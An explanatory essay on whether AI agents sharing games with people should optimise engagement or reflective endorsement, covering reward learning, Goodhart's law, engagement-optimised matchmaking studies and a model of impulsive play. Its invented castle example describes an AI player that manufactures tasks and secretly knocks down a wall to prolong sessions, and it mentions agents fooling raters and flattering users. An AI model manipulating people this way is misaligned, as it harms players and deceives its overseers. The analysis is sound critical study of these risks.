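# Engagement and reflective endorsement as objectives for AI agents that share games and other environments with people

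## The choice of objective, and the terms needed to discuss it

An AI agent is a program that observes an environment and chooses actions in it, usually to raise a score that its developers have set. When people share the environment, the developers must decide what the score should measure. One candidate is engagement, meaning how long people stay, how often they return, and how much they spend. Another is reflective endorsement, which means roughly that people still approve of what the agent did after they have thought it over and know the facts. Agents that pursue these two objectives may behave quite differently. Video games are convenient for studying the difference because game servers can record nearly everything a player does, and software-controlled teammates already play alongside people.

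### An invented case

In this invented example, with invented numbers, a player spends the evenings building a castle on a shared server. The server also runs an AI player, a software-controlled participant that acts in the same world as the humans and can carry stone, place blocks and write in the chat. Its developers are choosing between two policies, which are rules for what to do in each situation. Under policy A, the AI player helps finish whatever part of the castle the player is working on and then does nothing to prolong the session. The session lasts 60 minutes, and a week later the player rates it 8 out of 10. Under policy B, the AI player opens a new task whenever the player is about to leave, such as repairing a collapsed wall or visiting a trader who will be gone by morning. The session lasts 150 minutes, and a week later the player rates it 4 out of 10.

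Developers who count only minutes will choose policy B, and those who count only the later rating will choose policy A. Multiplying the rating by the minutes, on the theory that a long mediocre evening holds more enjoyment in total than a short good one, gives 480 for A and 600 for B. A weighted average can favor either policy. One such average divides the minutes by 150 and the rating by 10, so that neither exceeds 1, and gives the minutes weight w and the rating weight 1 − w. A then scores 0.8 − 0.4w and B scores 0.4 + 0.6w. The scores are equal at w = 0.4, and B scores higher at any greater w.

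Developers could also maximize minutes while requiring a later rating of at least 6. This rules out B. But a policy C that opened just one extra task and resulted in 100 minutes and a rating of 6 would beat A.

Which policy scores higher on engagement also depends on the metric and the period. If the developers counted evenings played over the next three months, policy A might score higher, since a player who rates evenings at 4 may stop playing. The conflict in this case is between later approval and the length of one session, and it may not arise with other measures of engagement.

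At least one AI company has published a position on this choice, though for chatbots and not for games. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, rejects fostering "excessive engagement or reliance" where this is not in the person's genuine interest. It accepts reliance that a person "would endorse on reflection", and says the model should be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is. The document describes what Anthropic intends, and acknowledges that training may fall short of it.

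### Objective, reward and training

An objective is the quantity that developers want to be as high as possible over a whole course of events. A reward is the number that an agent receives for a single step. In reinforcement learning the agent finds out by trial and error which actions bring reward. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explains this with a thermostat. The state is the room temperature, the actions are heater on and heater off, and the reward is 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of 70°F and 0 otherwise. At first the thermostat switches at random. Over many episodes the actions that led to more reward become more likely, until it heats a cold room and leaves a warm one alone. Formally, training searches for the policy π with the highest expected sum of rewards,

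J(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ) ],

where sₜ and aₜ are the state and the action at step t, r is the reward, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count.

Suppose the AI player on the castle server gets a reward of 1 for every minute the human player stays online. During its early random attempts, it might open a task just as the person is saying good night. If the person then stays another twenty minutes, those twenty points make the AI more likely to do the same next time. Enough repetitions produce policy B, without anyone having to program the collapsing wall.

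For many tasks nobody can write the reward as a formula, so developers learn it from people. The method has its roots in games. In 2017, as Lambert recounts, Christiano and colleagues had people choose between clips of an agent playing Atari games, fitted a model that predicted those choices, and trained the agent to maximise the predicted score. For language models the usual method has three steps. Developers first train a model that can answer users' questions. They then collect human preferences between its answers and fit a reward model to them. Finally, they use reinforcement learning to optimise the language model against the reward model, with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. In the standard version, each reply gets one reward and does not affect what the model sees next, so the training does not account for what happens to the person afterwards.

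Ratings of that kind are immediate feedback, which a person gives during or right after an interaction, before its consequences are known. Hindsight feedback comes after the person has seen the consequences or a simulation of them. The difference matters because people can be wrong in the moment. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) points out that an agent can fool raters into approving unhelpful actions, and that training on such ratings rewards deception.

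### Proxies and Goodhart's law

Minutes online and ratings are both proxies, measurable quantities that developers optimise in place of what they want. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a proxy reward is misspecified whenever it fails to rank outcomes in the same order as the true objective. If the developers want endorsement, and the later ratings track it, then playtime is misspecified in the castle case because it ranks B above A.

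A proxy can pass this test for years and fail once somebody optimises it. The economist Charles Goodhart remarked in 1975, about monetary policy, that a pattern found in past statistics is likely to break down once policymakers try to steer by it. This is now called Goodhart's law, and its popular wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", reached a wide public through Strathern (1997), *'Improving ratings'*, an anthropologist's study of auditing in British universities. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) credits that wording to Keith Hoskin. On the castle server, long evenings may well have been good evenings before anyone trained on playtime, since people stayed when they were enjoying themselves. An agent that invents emergencies produces long evenings of a kind that the old records did not contain, so the old correlation gives no information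 about them.

The severity of Goodhart's law depends on the gap between proxy and goal. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes what happens when only the outcomes with the highest proxy scores are kept. If the gap is seldom very large, those outcomes are also good. As very large gaps become more common relative to very good outcomes, the correlation between proxy and goal among the top scorers falls towards zero, and further optimisation is useless (the weak form of the law). In the strong form, the correlation turns negative and further optimisation does harm. Playtime looks like a candidate for the strong form, judging by plausibility rather than measurement, because there is a limit to how good an evening can be, but a person can play all night for poor reasons.

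Ratings have the same weakness. Lambert considers over-optimisation unavoidable when the reward is a learned model of human preferences, and lists its signs in early chatbots: stock phrases, hedging, excessive apology, and telling users what they want to hear. An AI player that maximised next week's rating could learn to flatter people, or to steer everyone towards small, easy castles.

A third option is to reward progress on the task. Laidlaw and colleagues built an AI assistant that helps people construct houses in an environment based on the building game Minecraft. Each block that brings the structure closer to the person's goal earns 1 point, each wrong block loses 1, and the person and the assistant share the score. The assistant cannot see the goal and must infer it from the person's actions. The researchers also tried rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks, but noted that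 this could be dangerous because such an assistant may gain by preventing the person from building so that it can place the blocks itself.

### Six notions that are easy to confuse

*Engagement* is behaviour that developers measure from logs, as playtime, return rate or spending, for example, without asking the person anything. Its opposite, churn, means stopping play for a set period, such as eight hours or seven days, even if the player later returns. *Wanting* is the drive to start or continue an activity. Playtime is an imperfect measure of wanting. A player who leaves the game running overnight to keep a place on a crowded server logs eight hours while asleep, and a student who stays away during exams may log none despite badly wanting to play.

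*Liking* is the pleasure felt during the activity. Someone on a losing streak may keep queuing for matches after they have stopped being fun. The distinction between wanting and liking comes from research on food and drugs. Berridge (2018), in *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*, recalls that he and his colleagues thought the two were aspects of the same thing until the late 1980s, when their studies of food reward in rats changed their minds. *Predicting Behavior With Implicit Measures* describes wanting as a quality that makes a thing grab attention and prompt approach, and adds that it normally rises and falls with liking. In addiction, however, the craving persists long after the drug has stopped giving pleasure. We would need evidence from players to know whether an evening of matches resembles this even faintly.

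*Wellbeing* is how a person's life or mood is going, as measured by scales of affect, life satisfaction or mental health. Enjoying a game does not always improve it. A player who enjoys a raid that ends at three in the morning may be miserable at work the next day, or may show no change on any of these scales.

*Regret* is a later judgment, usually with a bad feeling attached, that another available choice would have been better. (In learning theory, the word instead means a computed shortfall in reward.) A player whose mood and life are fine all month may still regret spending forty euros on a costume for a character. Regret is one kind of retrospective judgment, meaning any verdict on an experience after it has ended, even a hasty or ill-informed one such as a one-star rating given in irritation.

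*Reflective endorsement* is a favourable retrospective judgment that is considered, informed of the relevant facts and not the product of manipulation. Having no regrets is therefore not enough. Suppose the castle player was happy with the long evening but did not know that the AI player had knocked the wall down on purpose. The player has no regrets but does not reflectively endorse the evening, because they lack the fact most likely to change their verdict. Conversely, a player who regrets a late night the next morning may decide by the weekend, once rested, that it was worth staying up to finish the castle with a friend who was about to move away.

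Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, give a formal version of reflective endorsement. They consider how dissatisfied the person would be with the whole course of events, judged by the preferences they hold at the end. Dissatisfaction is high when the person would judge some readily available revision better, as the castle player might judge logging off after an hour. A policy is admissible only if this dissatisfaction stays below a set tolerance, so endorsement limits what the agent may do while it pursues another objective. The paper covers information and freedom from manipulation in its wider requirements, not in this condition.

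Kanwal and Tran also explain why the notions can differ. People have momentary wants, practical goals, longer commitments and general values at once, and these can conflict. One more task may satisfy a momentary want but break a promise to be in bed by eleven. An agent can act on any of these layers. Preference influence is a change that the agent's actions cause in what a person wants or how they judge. It is not always bad; for example, an AI player that gets someone interested in Gothic vaulting has influenced their preferences. It becomes a problem for measurement when the agent's score depends on the judgment that the agent has changed.

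### What games can show, and where they mislead

In a game, researchers can record the state of the world and every action in it, and can run the same situation again. In the study by Laidlaw and colleagues, each participant built a house once for practice, then built the same house four more times in random order: alone, with a simple imitation-trained assistant, with the new assistant and with a human expert. On average, participants rated the helpfulness of the imitation-trained assistant at 1.7 out of 5, the new assistant at 3.1 and the human expert at 4.0. The new assistant also reduced the number of blocks they had to place or break themselves. Few settings outside games allow such a clean comparison of policies with the same person. However, participants gave these ratings immediately, and it is unknown how they would have judged the assistants a week later.

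Play is also mostly voluntary. A player can usually quit easily, while an office worker may use a program because the employer bought it. Games are therefore a good setting for revealed preference, the inference that a person prefers what they choose. If staying is poor evidence of approval even among people who are free to leave, it is less reliable still where leaving is harder.

People already share game worlds with AI players. From 17 to 30 June 2026, the publisher Krafton ran a public test of PUBG Ally, an AI teammate for the shooting game *PUBG: Battlegrounds*. *You Can Play PUBG Duos with the NVIDIA ACE-Powered PUBG Ally* (Carcasole, 2026) reports that it searches for equipment, fights and finds its way without constant instruction, and responds to speech and text. Krafton calls it a "co-playable character", one that cooperates, adapts and remembers across sessions, in an interview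 the developers gave to NVIDIA, the chip company behind the underlying technology. NVIDIA also described the test as a way to collect player feedback to guide future agents in games. *From NPCs to Teammates* (AI and Games Conference, 2026), a November talk by Krafton's Hyunseung Kim, was billed as offering lessons from training with real players and from live deployment. The choice between policies like A and B is therefore a practical one for developers, some of whom have also considered matching players with opponents in ways that keep them playing.

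Results from games should be applied to other settings with caution because the stakes in games are usually low, except when spending or very heavy play is involved. A wasted evening is a small loss, and a person may never think about it enough to form a considered judgment, whereas someone who has come to depend on a chatbot for emotional support has much more to look back on.

The other feature is that players often adopt a goal only for the sake of pursuing it. *What Can I Do for You* (2026) compared ways an AI companion could help with puzzles in virtual reality games. When the companion solved the puzzle by itself, players had the lowest workload but a worse experience of the game. Players also dislike bot opponents and teammates that play too well, according to the head of game AI research at Krafton, cited in a Korean news report (곽, 2026, *크래프톤 "AI 봇 너무 잘하면 이용자가 싫어해…사람 같은 캐릭터 목표"*).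 Carcasole doubted that experienced players want such a teammate, since the point of a competitive game is to beat other people. At work, people often do the activity only to reach the goal. Askell and colleagues observe that someone who asks for a piece of code may not want to learn how to write it, in which case doing the whole job is the help they want. On the castle server, an AI player that finished the castle overnight would earn full marks for progress on the task but leave the human player with nothing to build.

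## How games measure engagement and optimise it

### The standard metrics

Game companies define their engagement metrics in slightly different ways, but these are the usual formulas:

| Metric | Formula |
|---|---|
| Day-n retention | players who first played on day 0 and played again on day n ÷ all players who first played on day 0 |
| Churn rate | players who do not play during a set period ÷ players active just before it |
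| Mean session length | total time in sessions ÷ number of sessions |
| Stickiness | average daily users ÷ monthly users |
| Average revenue per user | revenue in a period ÷ players active in that period |

Companies usually quote retention for days 1, 7 and 30. If 1,000 people first play on the castle server on a Monday, and 400 of them play on Tuesday, 150 the following Monday and 60 on day 30, the three figures are 40%, 15% and 6%. Someone who plays every day except day 7 counts as lost on day 7 and as retained on day 30.

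These averages can hide large differences between players. A stickiness of one third may mean that 300 people each play ten days a month, or that 50 play every day and 250 play six days each. If 20 players spend €50 each and 980 spend nothing, average revenue is €1 per user, although no player spent that amount. Measured session length also depends on how long a player must be idle before the software closes the session.

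The churn rate depends heavily on how long a player must be away to count as having churned. *EOMM* (Chen, Aghdaie and colleagues, 2017) studied a game from the publisher Electronic Arts (EA). Roughly 3% to 5% of players stopped playing for seven days after a match, depending on their recent results. A simulation of the same game used a period of eight hours instead, and nearly half the players churned after each match, though most of them had presumably stopped to work or sleep.

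The metrics can also conflict. *Experimentation in Gaming* (2025), a guide for developers, warns that selling lottery-style prizes may cause a short spike in revenue but drive away the players most prone to overspend, who end up dissatisfied.

### Engagement Optimized Matchmaking

Most competitive online games choose each player's opponents automatically. This matchmaking is usually meant to produce fair contests, so the software estimates each player's skill and pairs players with similar estimates. Chen, Aghdaie and their co-authors, most of whom worked at EA, doubted that fair matches are always the best way to keep people playing. Their alternative, Engagement Optimized Matchmaking (EOMM), chooses the pairs with the lowest predicted churn, meaning the fewest players expected to stop playing.

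In the EA game, the share of players who stopped playing for at least seven days varied with their last three results. It was 5.1% after three losses, 4.9% after two wins followed by a loss, 3.7% after three wins, and 2.6% to 2.7% after two losses followed by a win.

EOMM has three components. The first is a skill model, which estimates how likely one player is to beat another. The researchers used Glicko, a rating system that stores a skill estimate and the uncertainty about it. The second is a churn model, which predicts how likely a player is to stop playing after a win, a loss or a draw. Its inputs include the results, timing and goal difference of the player's last ten matches, and how often the player has played in the past eight hours, day, week and month.

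The third component does the pairing. It treats the waiting players as points in a graph, with a line between every two of them, and gives each line a weight equal to the expected sum of the two churn risks:

w(i, j) = Σₒ P(o) · [ cᵢ(o) + cⱼ(o) ].

Here o runs over the possible results of a match between i and j, P(o) is the probability of that result, and cᵢ(o) and cⱼ(o) are the two players' churn risks if it happens. The software must choose lines so that every player has exactly one partner and the total weight is as small as possible. This is called a minimum-weight perfect matching. A hundred players can pair off in about 10⁷⁸ ways, far too many to check, but known algorithms find the best pairing in a number of steps that grows with the cube of the number of players.

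Suppose a player who has lost two matches in a row meets one who has won two. If the first player wins, their churn risks are about 2.7% and 4.9%, which sum to 7.6%. If the first player loses, the risks are 5.1% and 3.7%, which sum to 8.8%. If we ignore draws, the weight of the pairing is therefore 8.8 − 1.2p, where p is the first player's chance of winning, so the system favours pairings in which the player on the losing streak is likely to win.

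A four-player example shows how this departs from fairness. We assume that two strong players have each lost twice in a row, two weak players have each won twice in a row, and a strong player beats a weak one 80% of the time. Pairing by skill puts the two losers together (2.7 + 5.1 = 7.8) and the two winners together (3.7 + 4.9 = 8.6), for a total of 16.4. Giving each strong player a weak opponent lowers the total to about 15.7, so EOMM chooses those pairs. If the streaks were swapped, the mismatched pairs would total about 17.1, and EOMM would pair by skill.

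These risks are averages over people who happened to have those records. Skill and the time of night, for example, may affect both whether someone breaks a losing streak and whether they come back. Arranging a win for someone who has just lost three times therefore might not lower their risk to that of someone who broke a streak without help.

### When fair matches are the worst choice

Chen and colleagues also worked out when equal-skill matching is optimal and when it is the worst possible policy. They assumed that churn depends only on the result of the next match, and that evenly matched players draw more often. Equal-skill matching is then the worst policy whenever

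c(win) + c(loss) < 2 · c(draw),

in other words when two players who draw are more likely to leave, taken together, than a winner and a loser. With invented risks of 3% after a win and 5% after a loss, fair matching would be worst if the risk after a draw were above 4%, and best if it were below 4%. If churn instead depended only on a player's state before the match, the choice of opponent would make no difference and random pairing would do as well as anything else.

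The condition does not apply to the EA game, where about 20% of matches ended in a draw regardless of the skill gap. Matchmaking could not change how often draws occurred, so any benefit from it had to come from differences between players, such as their recent records.

### The simulated gains

To test EOMM, the researchers used records of 36.9 million one-on-one matches that 1.68 million people played in the first half of 2016. They never tried it on actual players. In each round of the simulation they filled a waiting pool with players whose states came from the records, paired them, drew the results at random from the skill model's probabilities, and then drew at random who left, using the churn model's probabilities. They ran 10,000 rounds for each method and pool size. These are the average numbers of players who remained, with the percentages recalculated:

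| Pool size | Skill-based | Random | EOMM | EOMM against skill-based | EOMM against random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 52.52 | 51.81 | 51.90 | −1.2% | +0.2% |
| 200 | 103.96 | 103.97 | 104.24 | +0.3% | +0.3% |
| 300 | 156.05 | 156.09 | 157.50 | +0.9% | +0.9% |
| 400 | 207.43 | 207.09 | 209.37 | +0.9% | +1.1% |
| 500 | 259.24 | 259.65 | 261.19 | +0.8% | +0.6% |

The paper gives EOMM's gains over skill-based matching as 0.3%, 0.9%, 1.1% and 0.6% for the four larger pools, but the last two figures fit the comparison with random pairing instead. Correcting this mistake leaves the average at 0.7%. That average excludes the pool of 100, where EOMM did worse than skill-based matching. Including it lowers the average to 0.3%.

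The result for the smallest pool is odd, because EOMM should never lose on average. It could have chosen the skill-based pairs, and the simulation used the same churn model to choose the pairs and to decide who left. The researchers suggest that randomness matters more in small pools. But over 10,000 rounds, chance should shift each average by only about 0.05 players, and the gap is 0.62. An error in the simulation or the table seems more likely.

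Using the same model to choose pairs and to simulate the results also makes the test easy to pass. If the model is wrong about some real players, an optimiser will tend to pick pairs that look better than they are because of those errors, as Goodhart's law suggests. The simulation cannot reveal this because it assumes the model's predictions are correct.

Chen and colleagues also claimed that among people who play twenty rounds within eight hours, EOMM would retain 15% more, since 1.007²⁰ ≈ 1.15. The arithmetic is right, but the simulation does not support the claim. Only about 52% of simulated players stay after each round. At that rate, about two players in a million would be left after twenty rounds, and a 15% increase would still leave about two. Real people who play twenty matches in a sitting are much more persistent than average, so there is less churn to prevent among them, and the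 average gain of 0.7% may not apply. The simulation also drew a new pool of players every round, so it did not follow anyone from one match to the next.

### Planning several matches ahead

EOMM accounts only for the next match. In *Matchmaking Strategies for Maximizing Player Engagement in Video Games*, Chen, Elmachtoub and Lei (2022) looked for the policy that maximises engagement over all future matches. This is not the Chen who worked on EOMM. The full study has since appeared in *Management Science*.

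Their simplest model has two skill levels. Strong players always beat weak ones, players of equal skill each win half the time, and anyone who loses twice in a row quits for good. Engagement is the number of matches after which a player is still active. Let v_w be the expected engagement of a player who won their last match, and v_l that of a player who lost it and is therefore one loss from quitting. If everyone meets opponents of equal skill,

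v_w = 1 + ½v_w + ½v_l and v_l = ½ + ½v_w.

The solution, which Chen, Elmachtoub and Lei derive in their online appendix, is v_w = 5 and v_l = 3. From this we can work out what happens if a strong player who is about to quit gets one match against a weak player who has just won, and both then go back to even matches:

| | Even matches throughout | One mismatch, then even matches |
|---|---|---|
| Strong player, one loss from quitting | 3 | 6 |
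| Weak player, just won | 5 | 4 |
| Total | 8 | 10 |

The strong player is certain to beat the weak one and stays. The weak player can lose once without quitting, so both are still active after the match. Total engagement rises by two matches, although the weak player's expected total falls by one.

The optimal policy makes as many of these matches as possible, pairing low-skilled players who are in no danger of quitting with high-skilled players who are one loss away from it. When there are very many low-skilled players, it sometimes also uses low-skilled players who are themselves one loss from quitting, and in the model these players lose and leave.

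For a more realistic test, the researchers allowed more skill levels and less predictable churn, and estimated players' behaviour from 5.4 million matches on the chess site Lichess. INFORMS's *Smarter Matchmaking—Not Just Equal Skill—Could Keep Millions More Gamers Playing* (2026), a press release from the journal's publisher, reports a gain of 4% to 6% over skill-based matching, and of up to 50% under certain theoretical conditions. In the appendix, the researchers repeated the calculation with different starting mixes of skill and found gains of 3.2% to 6.9%. A policy that planned only one match ahead, with careful tie-breaking, came close to the optimum. Random pairing did worse than skill-based matching, whereas the two were nearly equal in the EA simulation. As in the EA study, the researchers estimated churn from records and did not test the policy on players.

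The appendix also proves that the benefit of such a policy is finite, because everyone eventually quits and total engagement is therefore finite under any policy. This contradicts the idea, which the appendix attributes to the EA researchers, that the policy's advantage compounds without limit.

### Bots, and who takes the losses

Logs from another game suggest that easy opponents keep people playing. According to a machine-generated summary, *Match experiences affect interest* analysed about six million matches by more than 262,000 players of the board game *Everybody's Marble*. Weaker opponents reduced churn more than even matches did, and much stronger opponents increased it. But a matchmaker that uses only human players cannot give everyone an easy match, because anyone matched with a weaker player is a stronger opponent for that player.

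Bots remove this limit, since a bot can lose any number of times without quitting. According to INFORMS, many gaming platforms already use AI-controlled opponents to help keep people engaged. Chen, Elmachtoub and Lei found that better matchmaking reduces the number of bots needed for the same engagement. Their 2022 abstract reported a 15% reduction on Lichess data, but the later journal version of *Matchmaking Strategies for Maximizing Player Engagement in Video Games* reports 3%. They also found that pay-to-win systems, in which players can buy an advantage, can increase engagement when most players are low-skilled, and that sometimes even low-skilled players who pay nothing are better off.

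"Better off" here can only refer to engagement, because neither this study nor the EA one included any questions for players. Lei says in the press release that the right policies can extend participation "without sacrificing overall balance". That may be true of the whole population, but the weak player in the table above gets a match they cannot win so that a stranger is more likely to play again. A player who knew this might well object, and neither method would detect the objection unless the player stopped playing.

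Delalleau and colleagues trained a neural network to predict how much players would enjoy a match, using ratings that players gave after each one. Chen and colleagues at EA later objected that nobody had shown, with real data, that such a system could collect enough ratings. The EA framework needs only logs, and Chen and colleagues note that a company could set it to maximise playing time or spending instead of retention.

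### What publishers say they do

Activision has described how it matches players in its shooting series *Call of Duty* in unusual detail. Its *Matchmaking Series* (2024) explains that the system looks for possible opponents for each waiting player every five seconds. It ranks them mainly by geographical distance, adjusts for differences in skill and type of controller, and relaxes its requirements the longer someone waits. Call of Duty's *An Inside Look at Matchmaking* (2024) adds that the system does not consider how much people play or spend, and that general multiplayer matchmaking does not use bots.

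If this is accurate, Activision, unlike EOMM, does not choose a player's next opponent by predicting whether that player will leave. But engagement still helps determine its matchmaking rules. Activision acknowledges that it has no direct measure of fun, and judges changes to them by how long people keep playing, how often they quit matches, match results and player surveys.

In early 2024, Activision gave skill less weight in matchmaking for half of the players of *Modern Warfare III* in North America. After a month, it divided them into ten groups by skill and compared them with the other half. Fewer players returned within 14 days in every group except the most skilled, where more did. Quit rates rose for 80% of players, and one-sided matches became more common at every level of skill. Activision acknowledges that the effect on returning players may look small but expects it to compound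 "just like interest", though the test was too short to show whether it does.

This was an experiment on real players, so it is stronger evidence than either simulation, at least for this game. It also reverses who benefits and who is worse off in Chen, Elmachtoub and Lei's model. In *Call of Duty*, closer matching benefits most players but leaves the best ones worse off, because their matches are harder. When Activision tried matching players even more strictly by skill, quit rates fell for 90% of players, but highly skilled players fared worse and the company did not adopt the change.

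Activision also reports that people quit more often when they have less fun, as measured by its surveys, and that one-sided matches are associated with less fun. This gives some support for using quit rates as a proxy. It also casts doubt on EOMM's assumption that an opponent affects churn only through the result, since a crushing defeat and a narrow one count as the same result. However, the surveys ask about fun, and people can have fun playing and regret it later.

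Players' complaints about strict skill-based matching eventually had an effect. In July 2024, the Call of Duty team predicted that low- and mid-skill players would avoid a playlist that ignored skill. But PC Gamer reported that *Black Ops 7* launched in late 2025 with "minimal skill consideration" as the default. Pure Xbox's *Call Of Duty Dev Clarifies Skill-Based Matchmaking Options In Black Ops 7* (2025) explains that most playlists were "Open", with little weight on skill, and one was "Standard".

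In August 2026 the company published a comparison of the two, quoted in Insider Gaming's *Modern Warfare 4 Beta Matchmaking Will Use ‘New System’*. For 80% of players, Open matches had 32.7% higher quit rates and 59.2% more "Not Fun" ratings. The ratings are useful because they come from the players themselves. But players could choose their playlist, so the differences may partly reflect who chose each one and which game modes it offered.

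*CHAMP* (2026) describes another live matchmaker, which aims directly for close matches in a team battle game. Its developers compared it with the existing system for over 30 days among tens of millions of players. They judged it by how often one team got far ahead in gold or kills, which happened in significantly fewer matches under the new system.

Many players suspect that publishers secretly optimise for engagement, and publishers have studied the idea. Besides the EA paper, *EnMatch*, by Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, describes a method from the game company NetEase that is meant to keep matches fair while increasing engagement. When players accused NetEase's *Marvel Rivals* of using such a system, the game's official account replied that it "does not use EOMM", PC Gamer reported. Some players answered with screenshots of the NetEase paper. The paper shows that the company was interested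 in the method, but not that *Marvel Rivals* uses it.

Call of Duty's makers deliberately do not announce their matchmaking tests, because knowing about them could change how players behave and what they report. This secrecy makes the question harder to settle, so players run their own tests. Highton (2026), in *Does Modern Warfare 4 Have SBMM or Open Matchmaking?*, first reported that the newest game in the series had no open matchmaking, then reversed this after a player's tests suggested that some playlists had it.

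A player's own record is especially weak evidence of manipulation. Activision calculates that even if every match were perfectly balanced, about 3% of players would lose any given five matches in a row. Among a million players, roughly 30,000 would have such a losing streak by chance.

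## Why continued play may not show what a person wants

EOMM judges a match by whether the two players keep playing afterwards. The case for regarding this as a benefit to the players, and not only to the publisher, rests on two premises:

1. People continue an activity when they prefer it to the alternatives.
2. What people prefer is good for them.

If both premises are true, it seems to follow that the longer people continue, the better off they are. The first premise applies revealed preference to the decision to stay. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) describes it as ubiquitous in online platforms' models of their users.

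There are good reasons to start from what people do. A player who stays gives up something else, such as sleep, whereas a rating requires no such sacrifice and may be careless. The player also knows things the developer does not, such as how dull the alternatives are that evening. Developers who overrule players' choices for the players' own good need another way to judge what is good for them, and may substitute their own tastes. Someone who plays chess for six hours on a Sunday may be right to do so, and an AI player that kept recommending a walk would be annoying.

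Surveys also yield orders of magnitude less data than logs do, as Kleinberg and colleagues note. If players had answered a question after one in every thousand matches in the EA study, there would have been about one answer for every 46 players, far too few to learn what any particular person enjoys.

### Two systems that share control

Kleinberg and colleagues compare a platform to a party host who sees a guest empty a bowl of potato chips. The host may conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, when the guest was hoping somebody would take it away. Like the well-meaning host, the platform in their model aims only to make its users happy. Any harm comes from its assumption that people who stay longer must be happier.

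In the model, a person receives items one after another. On social media these would be posts or videos, and on the castle server they could be building tasks. Two systems share control of when to stop. The impulsive one, system 1, reacts to the item just finished. If that item appeals to it, the person takes the next item without considering whether to leave. Otherwise the decision passes to system 2, which is deliberate and looks ahead. System 2 also decides whether to start a session at all. Four quantities determine what happens:

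| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| v̄ | average value of an item to system 2, while it still wants items |
| W | value of spending the same time on something else |
| q | probability, after each item, that system 2 wants another |
| p | probability that an item appeals to system 1, so that the person goes on regardless |

The researchers call q the content's span and p its moreishness.

A session begins with items that system 2 wants. There is at least one, a second with probability q, a third with probability q², and so on, which makes 1 + q + q² + … = 1/(1 − q) items on average. Each has a net value of v̄ − W. Then system 2 has had enough, and further items are worth nothing to it, but the person leaves only when system 1 lets go. One unwanted item follows with probability p, a second with probability p², and so on, for an average of p/(1 − p). Each of these costs W, the value of what the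 person could have been doing instead. If T is the number of items in a session and S its total net value to system 2, then

E[T] = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p),

E[S] = (v̄ − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p).

System 2 foresees all this on average. If E[S] would be negative, the person does not start, and both quantities are zero.

We can choose numbers that reproduce the two policies on the castle server. Suppose each task takes ten minutes, W is 1, v̄ is 3 and q is 5/6, so that the player wants six tasks on average. The only thing that changes is how hard the AI player makes it to stop:

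| p | Wanted tasks | Unwanted tasks | Minutes | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (policy A) | 6 | 0 | 60 | 12 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 1 | 70 | 11 |
| 0.75 | 6 | 3 | 90 | 9 |
| 0.9 (policy B) | 6 | 9 | 150 | 3 |
| 0.923 | 6 | 12 | 180 | 0 |
| 0.95 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

As p rises from 0 to 0.923, sessions triple in length and the player's utility falls to zero. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only moreishness varies, sessions are always longest exactly where utility reaches zero. Beyond that point the player goes "cold turkey" and stops coming. A developer who raised p in small steps would see sessions lengthen steadily and then suddenly collapse.

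In a real population the collapse would be gradual, because people differ in what else they could be doing. Suppose W is spread evenly between 0 and 3 across players. Under policy A everyone plays. Under policy B only the 40% with W below 1.2 play. They play two and a half times as long, so total playtime is unchanged, but average utility across the whole population falls from 9 to 3.6. Mean session length alone would make policy B look like a success. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest watching how many people come as well as how long they stay, because longer sessions among fewer people are a warning sign.

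### When engagement is a good guide

Longer sessions can also mean the game has improved. If the AI player thought of more interesting things to build, q might rise from 5/6 to 14/15 while p stayed at 0. Sessions would again last 150 minutes, but the person's utility would be 30 instead of 3. Someone who saw only the session lengths could not distinguish this case from policy B.

A change often affects several quantities at once. For example, a visiting trader with rare stone makes it harder to leave but may also make the evening more enjoyable. Suppose v̄ rises from 3 at p = 0 towards 3⅔ as p approaches 1. Utility first increases, from 12 to 13 at p = 0.5, because the better tasks more than make up for one unwanted task. It then declines, reaching zero at p ≈ 0.94. Some moreishness is worth having in this case, but an agent that maximises session length will add far more than the best amount.

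Whether engagement and utility diverge therefore depends on the range of content available to the platform. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if the most engaging content is strictly worse for the person than the best content, it must have higher moreishness, or a longer span and a lower value per item, or all three.

Long span and low value can occur together without impulsiveness. The researchers' example is a long series of instructional videos where one short video would have been enough. The AI player could have the same effect by fetching stone slowly, so that the castle takes twelve tasks instead of six and each is worth 1.5 instead of 3. With p = 0, the session doubles to two hours and utility falls from 12 to 6. The person still prefers each task to leaving, so the first premise holds throughout, but the longer session is worse. Choosing to continue shows that the next task is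 better than the alternative, but not by how much.

Conversely, maximising engagement is nearly harmless if no content is very moreish and all of it has about the same value. If p never exceeds ε, and v̄ is always within δ of some v₀, the loss of utility is at most

2δ · E[T*] + ε(v₀ + δ)/(1 − ε),

where E[T*] is the expected session length under the policy that is best for the person. With ε and δ both 0.1, v₀ = 3 and a best session of six tasks, the loss is at most about 1.5 out of roughly 12. Kleinberg and colleagues compare such content to salad, which a host can safely keep refilling.

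To find out which situation they are in, developers could ask people after each session how good it was, but they must compare the ratings between policies. Suppose the AI player raises p from 0 to 5/6, so that p equals q. The average session grows from 6 tasks to 11, and utility falls from 12 to 7. Under the new policy, longer sessions are still better than shorter ones, because each extra task adds half a wanted task on average, which is worth 1.5, and uses time worth 1. A developer who found that long sessions got higher ratings might therefore conclude that the AI player should prolong them further, even though prolonging them made sessions worse on average.

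Another method, proposed by Kleinberg and colleagues, is to insert breaks rather than ask questions. A break gives someone who is playing only on impulse a chance to leave, and it hardly affects someone who still wants to continue. For example, the AI player could say that the wall is finished and this would be a good place to stop. If sessions became much shorter, many of the lost minutes were probably unwanted, though a polite player might also take the remark as a hint to leave.

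The model is not based on data, and it assumes that system 2's preferences are the person's real ones. In the model, further items have no value once system 2 has had enough, however much the person enjoys them. But someone who always deliberately plans to go home and work may later be glad that they stayed another hour with friends. The model also assumes that people predict their own behaviour correctly on average and that their habits never change.

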